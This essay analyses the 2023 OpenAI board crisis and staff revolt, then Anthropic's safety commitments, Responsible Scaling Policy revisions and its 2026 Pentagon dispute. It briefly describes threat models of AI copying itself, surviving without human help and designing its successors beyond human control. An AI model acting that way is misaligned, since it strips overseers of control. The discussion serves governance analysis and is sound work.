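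The staff sent their letter on Monday, and the directors gave in late on Tuesday. Of the four who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

### The board's reasons

In the announcement quoted by OODA Loop, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It gave no examples. Most of what is now known about its reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

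Bloomberg reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

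Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had complained to Altman in writing as early as September 2022 about constant panic and changing priorities. Hao's book describes a similar grievance after Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when some of Dario Amodei's team thought Altman had told them Microsoft would get less access to OpenAI's technology than it received.

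Complaints from different people over four years are harder to dismiss as a plot, although Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's word for several episodes and had not spoken to other people involved because, he said, it "didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

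### Whether safety was the cause

Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Shear, who had asked about the reasons before he took the job, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, also blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. Murati testified that her own concerns were "completely management related". Nobody has testified that the directors wanted to stop a particular model or delay a particular launch.

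But some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She made sure that the model went through the review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication with them. Toner told the court that the pattern included resistance to the board's oversight.

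The directors were therefore defending their ability to supervise Altman, without which they could do nothing about safety. This was a form of caution, because they accepted a serious risk to the company to keep control of its leader. The dismissal is not evidence that Altman was about to release something dangerous.

Toner may also have been protecting her position. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board. Sutskever testified that he had supported this at one point. But his complaints about Altman were older than the article, so the quarrel over it cannot have started the effort to remove Altman.

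### The staff letter

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed the letter by the end of Monday, November 20. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, two new independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the full letter.

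Murati was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever signed too, three days after he had told Altman he was out, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Most of the other signers were unlikely to know that Murati was a main source of the complaints against Altman. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the directors had mattered (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

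Money gave many employees a reason to sign the letter. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor), the sale was in its final stages, but by Saturday three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected it to happen, at least at that price. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Business Insider later reported that longtime staff with the most money and influence had drafted the letter.

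The share sale helps explain why senior employees organised so quickly. It explains less well why people who had joined that autumn, with few or no shares to sell, signed at about the same rate. They must have, because only 23 people in the whole company did not sign.

Peer pressure better explains the last few hundred signatures. Neowin counted nearly 500 signers earlier on Monday, and by the evening only a small minority of employees had not signed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the few who refused. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. The letter did ask for two "lead independent directors", which he evidently thought was not enough. He also said there had been pressure to sign. Before OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, a company lawyer asked him whether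 he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the board's dispute with Altman, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. OpenAI had other complaints against him, including that he had shared a document with outside researchers, so his refusal to sign may not have been why he was dismissed. But the company did remember who had not signed, as an employee might have feared in November 2023.

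The staff also had reason to distrust the directors, given what they knew. The signers complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence", and Murati had pressed them for a fuller justification. PYMNTS reported that Shear promised an investigation of a process that had "seriously damaged our trust". If the signers had only wanted an explanation, they could have asked for Shear's investigation to finish before anyone resigned or returned, but they demanded a particular result first.

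The two signers who have explained themselves most fully both say they wanted to save the company. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Murati said in June 2026 that it would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Sutskever's account is fairly credible, because signing made him look foolish and he lost his board seat. He also testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, but at the time of his testimony he still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers.

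Murati's case is more complicated because she had criticised Altman to the directors, but then exchanged 78 text messages with him between Sunday evening and Monday morning about how to get him back. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see who would win and didn't realise that her own choice could decide it. But someone who cared only about her career might have tried harder to keep the top job. Murati also asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Demis Hassabis or Musk. Her fear of rivals gave her a reason to bring Altman back, although the same fear had led the founders to limit any one person's control.

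The threat to join Microsoft may be weak evidence of the other signers' motives. Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that it was a bluff and that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, partly because they would have lost valuable benefits. If so, the staff named Microsoft because they thought it would frighten the directors. A sincere threat would suggest that the signers mainly wanted to keep working together, which they could have done by moving as a group. People who wanted AGI to remain under a nonprofit's control should have hesitated to take their skills to one of the world's largest companies.

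Later accounts probably understate employees' doubts. Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing their vested equity if they criticised it, and Fortune (2024) described this as an important reason for their silence. Those who stayed had the usual reasons to be tactful about their employer. The unity didn't last. Within six months several prominent insiders had quit, and some accused the company of abandoning its principles.

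The 747 people who signed the letter did so for different reasons. Money and attachment to Altman probably mattered most to those who organised it, and the directors' silence made it easy for everyone else to agree. Once most of the staff had signed, refusing took more conviction than signing.

### Research on loyalty at work

Organizational psychologists study a related kind of loyalty, in which employees do something wrong for their employer's benefit. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) surveyed a few hundred employees across two studies. They measured organizational identification, which is how much people define themselves by their membership of an organization. They also asked whether respondents would, for example, exaggerate the quality of the company's products or hide bad news about them from customers if this would help the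 company.

They expected people who identified strongly with their employer to be more willing to do such things, but found this mainly among employees who also believed strongly in returning favours. So someone who cares a great deal about her company may still be unwilling to lie for it, but she may be more willing if she feels she owes it something. Many people at OpenAI had reason to feel indebted to Altman, who said in a 2023 interview that he still approved every hire.

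In three studies in China and the United States, Chen, Chen and Sheldon (2016), in *Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win*, found that employees who identified more with their organization were more willing to act unethically for it, partly because they found ways to excuse the act, such as telling themselves it was for a good cause. The link was stronger among employees who thought their industry was very competitive. The third study was an experiment with an imagined workplace, so it gives some evidence that identification causes this willingness. A meta-analysis by Luan and colleagues (2023) also found that identification and unethical acts for the employer tend to go together. But most of this research relies on what employees report about themselves, and people may not know or admit how far they would go.

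*The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness-Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) examines the decision to report wrongdoing. In one study, 74 people described a time when they had reported something unethical, and 61 described a time when they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used about ten times as many words related to fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used about twice as many words related to loyalty. People may have chosen reasons that fit what they had already done, so the psychologists also ran experiments. Participants who had just written a short essay on the importance of fairness were more willing to report wrongdoing than those who had written about loyalty.

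These were small online studies, and an essay's effect may fade within the hour. In 2019 the same psychologists analysed a survey of tens of thousands of US federal employees and again found that moral concerns helped to predict who reported wrongdoing. Employees may also keep quiet out of fear, which outsiders cannot tell apart from loyalty. When OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in 2026, the researchers warned that others would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

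*Blind Loyalty?* (2016), by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, reported nine studies in which loyal members of a group generally cheated less than others, but cheated more when competition was intense. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, so this result needs more support than most. It is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings on competitive industries, and frontier AI is highly competitive.

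None of these studies is about a staff revolt. Signing a public letter is neither dishonest nor secret, and many signers thought they were correcting an injustice. The research fits Sutskever and Murati better. They put fairness ahead of loyalty to Altman when they reported his conduct to the people who supervised him, but they reversed themselves out of loyalty to OpenAI when they came to believe that the company might not survive.

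Sutskever's reaction to another proposal that weekend shows how strong this loyalty was. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much more supportive than he was. Asked why he had opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." He gave no argument for his opposition, even though he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI.

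### Why the board could not enforce its decision

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale later concluded that they had acted within it, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and in the computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft was offering to provide Altman with computing power and to hire the researchers who followed him.

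The side that could more easily do without the other got what it wanted at both OpenAI and DeepMind. OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had promised to hire them all together, so nobody had to risk leaving alone. At DeepMind, Google could refuse Hassabis independent oversight in 2021 because he was unlikely to abandon his life's work.

When OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. The remark angered the staff, who quoted it in their letter, but it follows from OpenAI's structure, in which the company was only a means to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. If directors would never accept the company's collapse, staff can prevent them from dismissing its leader by threatening to cause that collapse. Fortune (2023) quoted a corporate governance specialist, Schloetzer,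 who thought splitting up OpenAI's staff could reduce "the pace of innovation". A slower pace might have been an advantage for a board responsible for safety.

If the staff had all gone to Microsoft, though, they would have stayed together and continued much the same work for a company with no nonprofit board above it. By refusing to give in, the directors might have kept control of OpenAI but lost their authority over the people building AGI. If the threat to leave was a bluff, they might have won by waiting a week, but they had no way of knowing. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", so they may have come close to testing the threat.

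The directors were partly responsible for their weak position. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he testified that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. The directors dismissed Altman when the staff were about to sell shares, and they relied on an interim chief executive who would not defend the decision. They might have kept enough of the staff to continue if they had agreed on a successor, written an account of their reasons and arranged for a few senior employees to support it in public.

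They would still have faced a problem common to all lab boards. A board is most likely to want to remove a chief executive for taking risks when the company is growing fast, which is also when its staff own the most valuable shares, have the most job offers and admire their leader most. At such a time, the board can in practice dismiss the chief executive only if the staff already trust it or have no other employer they could join together.

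### Whether the staff were right

The staff had a good case for resisting. Four directors, only one of whom worked at OpenAI, had removed the leader of a successful company, given a one-sentence reason and replaced his successor two days later. Without a fuller explanation, the staff could not tell whether the directors were protecting the mission or settling a quarrel. They were also right to suspect that the directors had not checked their evidence thoroughly. WilmerHale later found that the board was entitled to remove Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

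The directors had some excuse for their silence. Much of their evidence came from Murati, who still worked at OpenAI, and they could not publish it without exposing her. An OpenAI lawyer was also warning Toner that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign. But the directors could have told the staff, without naming anyone, that senior colleagues had brought them the complaints. This would have answered the charge that outsiders had acted on a whim.

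The staff can be faulted for demanding that Altman return before anyone had investigated him. They were entitled to an explanation, and perhaps to a new board, but their demand made the explanation irrelevant and showed future directors that they could lose their own seats for dismissing a popular chief executive. In June 2026 Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). Her signature had been the first on the staff's letter, which defeated one of the few such checks, OpenAI's board.

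## Mission identity: Anthropic's safety commitments

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues, including several leading researchers. Anthropic has since presented itself as the lab that takes the dangers of AI most seriously, and many of its staff joined for that reason. If a moral mission makes a lab more careful, the effect should be easiest to find at Anthropic.

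### Leaving OpenAI

Futurism attributes the departures to OpenAI's decision to take billions of dollars from Microsoft and stop sharing its technology. Amodei denied this in 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left over the Microsoft deal or over selling access to GPT-3, which he had helped to do. He said that he and his colleagues had their own idea of how to build AI cautiously and honestly, and that trying it was more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's.

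Amodei was speaking years later, and a founder has reason to describe a quarrel as a difference of principle. His team's distrust of Altman, which Karen Hao's book describes, probably played a part too.

The founders had also done much to start the race they worried about. Anthropic credits some of them with the 2019 research showing that AI improves predictably as models get larger, and with leading the training of GPT-3. Other labs could learn from both that spending more on computing would produce better models.

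### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

The founders believed that a careful lab could do things at the frontier that nobody could do from behind it. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that some dangers and some remedies appear only in large models, and that compelling evidence that such models are dangerous requires working with one. The company also wanted practice in quickly putting new safety research into working products. It planned to make public commitments about when it would build more capable models, and to let outsiders test its models.

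The theory is most persuasive about the possibility that safety turns out to be extremely hard. Anthropic described three kinds of future. If existing methods are nearly good enough, its choices matter less, because a disaster is unlikely anyway. If the problem is hard but solvable, its research could make the difference. If nobody can make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to prove this and "to sound the alarm" so that the world could stop developing it. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though the worst case were possible until it had enough evidence to rule it out, because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

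A warning from Anthropic would carry weight because the company would be arguing against its own business. Anthropic also admitted the main difficulty, that safety research on frontier models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, and called this "a balancing act".

In his notes, *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the document "awfully unpersuasive". He objected that it never discussed incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that it did not explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The less-careful-rival argument assumes that the careful lab will stay careful under pressure. Matuschak's complaint is about this premise, which is the easiest to assert and the hardest to keep true. Anthropic's decisions since 2022 provide some evidence on whether it holds.

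### Withholding Claude and Mythos

In 2022, Anthropic kept Claude for research and gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A company interested only in sales would have launched first, so the founders' convictions affected this decision.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did little to slow other developers. Rumours about the chatbot were among the reasons OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out in 13 days, so Anthropic added to the pressure on its competitors just by having a good model. The decision also couldn't set an example, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew what Anthropic was holding back.

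The 2022 reasoning also works only for a company willing to follow others. A lab can wait for the public state of the art to catch up while somebody else is advancing it, but by 2026 Anthropic was often in front. In April that year, it declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That was a different reason from the 2022 one.

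Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, says the true gain was probably somewhat smaller. Withholding Mythos from the public cost the company revenue and reduced the risk that criminals would misuse it, but Anthropic could still use the model to build the next one faster.

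### The 2023 promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for when it would stop developing more powerful models. Anthropic (2023) modelled the rules on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

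Anthropic promised to test a model at least every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a sixfold margin before the model reached the level of danger described. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would pause training. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

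In the policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also rejected the excuse that rivals run the same risks, writing in a footnote that another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and even then required the company to consult governments.

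However, Anthropic could rewrite the policy by a board vote, provided the board first consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

The Responsible Scaling Policy made Anthropic more careful. In May 2025 the company introduced its Level 3 safeguards, including programs called classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. It was unsure at the time whether its new model had reached the capability threshold that required them. Anthropic (2026) described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. The company has not reported that the policy ever stopped a training run.

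The company also loosened its rules over time. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses, including tests that ran three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it introduced the Level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). That month, a critic posted *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company had also promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. It set some of the thresholds in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still called its higher levels "largely undefined".

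### The 2026 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which changed the conditions for stopping.

| | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
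|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| If rivals run similar risks | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May count in favour of going ahead, but if it plays a major role the board and the Trust must approve |
| Finances | Plan so that the company can afford a pause | No equivalent commitment |
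| Disclosure | Share test results where possible | Publish a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new conditions for delay apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is under control, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. These conditions do not cover the most likely situation, in which several labs are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic could then continue if it explained why the benefits justified the risk.

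Anthropic mainly argued that one lab's pause might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the less-careful-rival argument, which the 2023 footnote was meant to exclude. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training by itself, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

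Anthropic also said that its tests could no longer show that some risks were low but could not show that they were high either, so the evidence for a pause would be too weak to persuade other companies or governments. It added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged that security able to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

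That last reason is an odd one for dropping a promise to pause, because the company had promised to pause if safeguards were missing. The timing is also awkward. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but the rule was getting closer to requiring something expensive.

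There is still a respectable case for the change. If a test result would force a company to shut down its main business, everyone who interprets the test has a reason to find that the model passed, which could corrupt the safety research. The new reports let staff describe a danger without automatically halting the company. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the independent institute GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

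OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, later found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, a change the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

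Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and has given the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes help people who already want to be careful, but they do not serve the original promise's purpose of binding a management that no longer wants to be. The company's safety identity was not enough to preserve that promise, even though the promise had not yet required a pause. The company's own explanation is fear of rivals. Money explains the change about as well, because stopping would have been very expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

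### The dispute with the Pentagon

Later that week Anthropic accepted a serious loss for a principle. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that the US military was using Claude and had used it in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports Amodei's statement that the company's contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

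The Pentagon now wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the excluded uses. But the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company did not agree by 5:01 pm on Friday, February 27, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. No American company had ever received that label, which the government reserves for suppliers linked to its adversaries. Officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards.

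Amodei refused on the Thursday. He argued that AI was not yet good enough to run autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Built In reported.

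The formal designation in March was narrower than Hegseth's post. It required contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon (The Next Web, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to its other customers (CTV News, *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*). Anthropic still stood to lose a $200 million contract and perhaps its partnerships with other defence suppliers, and it promised to go to court (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*).

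Amodei refused knowing that he risked the threatened penalties. He could easily have justified agreeing by arguing that the military would be better off with Claude than with a less careful lab's model, since the Pentagon had said it did not want the two uses and other companies were willing to supply it. Anthropic had just applied that reasoning to pausing, but Amodei did not apply it here.

The most likely explanation for the two decisions is that Anthropic could lose the contract and still be a frontier lab, but would have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused for long. Its theory of how to do good depends on being at the frontier. A safety mission of this kind can therefore make a company firm about how customers use its models but much less firm about whether to build the next one.

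Commercial motives may have contributed. Many customers and most of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire would probably dislike a company that assisted in mass surveillance, and staff who had joined for the mission might have left. But nobody could have been confident in February that the goodwill would be worth more than the government's hostility. By the end of May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than any other AI lab, so the punishment evidently had not crippled the company.

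The administration claimed that Amodei was making military policy in place of elected officials, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). A company can normally refuse to sell something, and Anthropic was keeping old limits, not adding new ones. But if a few labs come to control technology that armies depend on, leaders who act on conscience will have a great deal of power that nobody voted to give them. A future chief executive might also set limits that people who approve of Amodei's would oppose.

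### The June 2026 proposal

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. In a standard exercise in making a small model train faster, Anthropic's best model achieved a 52-fold speedup, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. Anthropic warned that AI might eventually design its successors without people, and that people might then lose control of it.

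Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for such a global mechanism. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a credible way to check that they had. heise online's *Skynet scenario* summarises the worry that less cautious developers could otherwise use the pause to catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).

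Critics doubted that Anthropic meant its proposal. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", and that there was no chance of a slowdown anyway. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days before, and a claim that its product may soon improve itself appeals to investors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused it of seeking rules that would slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) treated the proposal as another exaggerated alarm, pointing out that unemployment was only 4.3% despite predictions that AI would eliminate jobs. The unemployment figure is a fair reply to those predictions, but it has little bearing on whether people could lose control of self-improving AI.

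Anthropic sacrificed almost nothing at the time by making the proposal. It called for a mechanism that did not exist, set conditions that depended on its competitors, and committed only to holding discussions. Meanwhile, its engineers kept automating their work. This fits the company's view that pausing alone would only change who was in front, but a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would behave the same way.

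The proposal did more than advertise Anthropic. A lab that has publicly described the conditions under which it would stop will find it harder to refuse if those conditions are met. The proposal also gave employees at Anthropic and other companies a position they could support without asking their own employer to concede to competitors, and more than a thousand of them later signed a similar statement.

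### Work as a calling

Psychologists have studied what happens when people regard their work as a moral duty, mostly in lower-status jobs than AI development. In *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed 982 keepers from 157 zoos. Zookeeping is dirty, badly paid work with few chances of promotion, yet many keepers felt they were born to do it.

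Keepers with a strong sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important. They were also more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, which makes them easy to exploit, because a manager knows they will not leave over money. But they also expected more of their zoo, which they thought had a moral duty to the animals, and they watched the management for signs that it was neglecting this duty.

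The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot prove that a calling causes these attitudes. Keepers might have come to describe their work as a calling because that helped them make sense of sacrifices they had already made.

If AI researchers are similar, a safety-minded lab should get long hours and loyal service from its staff, but also a lot of criticism. Anthropic makes some use of that criticism in its 2026 policy, where it promised to show regular staff its full risk reports, let them report violations anonymously, and not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Coxon's criticism on leaving the company also fits this pattern.

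The zookeepers, however, felt called to care for animals, whose interests they could easily tell from the zoo's. An Anthropic researcher who feels called to make AI safe will judge the company by whether it does so. But if she believes the world's safety depends on Anthropic's success, anything that helps the company, including a faster release, will look to her like part of the mission. Her calling will then resemble the organizational identification that makes employees more willing to excuse their employer.

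Unlike zookeepers, who give up income for their work, Anthropic's employees can become rich from theirs, so their long hours are much weaker evidence of a calling.

### Moral licensing

Other research, on moral licensing, suggests that people who have recently done something good feel freer to do something bad. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported an early version of this effect in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). Some participants first had the chance to pick an outstanding Black applicant for a job. They were then more willing than other participants to say that a different job would suit a white person better, apparently because they had already shown that they were not prejudiced.

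In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to donate to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

Larger studies have found much less. Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and Meijers (2014) tried three times to repeat the 2009 result, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, and failed each time. A 2015 meta-analysis by three of the same researchers combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. But studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method reduced the effect to about 0.2 and another to roughly zero.

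If moral licensing applies to Anthropic, each sacrifice makes the next compromise easier. Its leaders might think that defying the Pentagon had earned the company the right to release a model a little early. In February 2026, the company weakened its promise to pause, and two days later Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand. That order doesn't quite match what moral licensing predicts, but it doesn't rule it out, because both decisions had been in preparation for weeks or longer.

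The evidence for moral licensing is weak, so it is a poor explanation for anything Anthropic has done. A simpler mechanism is that people who are sure they are more careful than others give themselves the benefit of the doubt and trust their own exceptions more than a rival's. Unlike moral licensing, this does not require them to have done something good first.

### The founders' equity and control

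Anthropic's founders have given unusually strong evidence that they do not care mainly about money. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). At the May valuation, a founder with 1% of the company would give away about $7.7 billion and keep about $1.9 billion. The pledge would therefore not require the founders to live very differently, and most of the giving is still to come.

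The pledge doesn't reduce the founders' power. Under the structure in Anthropic's filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but the seven founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away their equity without losing this vote. It ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

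This arrangement could support caution. Ordinary shareholders might sue or revolt if a company stopped training its best product, but founders who cannot lose a vote have less to fear from them. The arrangement also means that Anthropic's founders will not be able to blame shareholders if the company declines to pause in a dangerous situation.

But people who want influence, or a place in history, would also gladly trade money for lasting control. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure that would have been safe only as long as Musk's intentions were good. Anthropic's structure is better because it divides power among seven people and a trust. It still depends heavily on a small group of colleagues who all believe in their own mission and may therefore make the same mistake.

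### Whether the belief in superior care is justified

Anthropic's critics think its identity as a safety-focused company has made it respectable to join the AI race. In their view, people who would be ashamed to work for a reckless company can build equally powerful models at a careful one, and the more they trust their own care, the less reason they see to stop. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, described the whole industry as "sprinting toward a cliff".

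Defenders can reply that the belief might be true. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's latest safety index, in which seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators. It received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and xAI failed. The reviewers mostly share the institute's worries about AI and had no evident reason to flatter the company. However, a third of a grade is a small margin on which to justify joining a dangerous race. Anthropic's caution has to do enough good to outweigh any harm it causes by speeding up the race, and the similar grades suggest that the leading labs are more alike than Anthropic's theory requires.

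Anthropic's best defence is its influence on others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its 2023 commitments. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Anthropic believes its policy encouraged the other labs and helped inform these laws. It credited Paul Christiano and the nonprofit ARC Evals with developing the framework, but a nonprofit could not have shown that a company can follow such rules and still sell a leading model.

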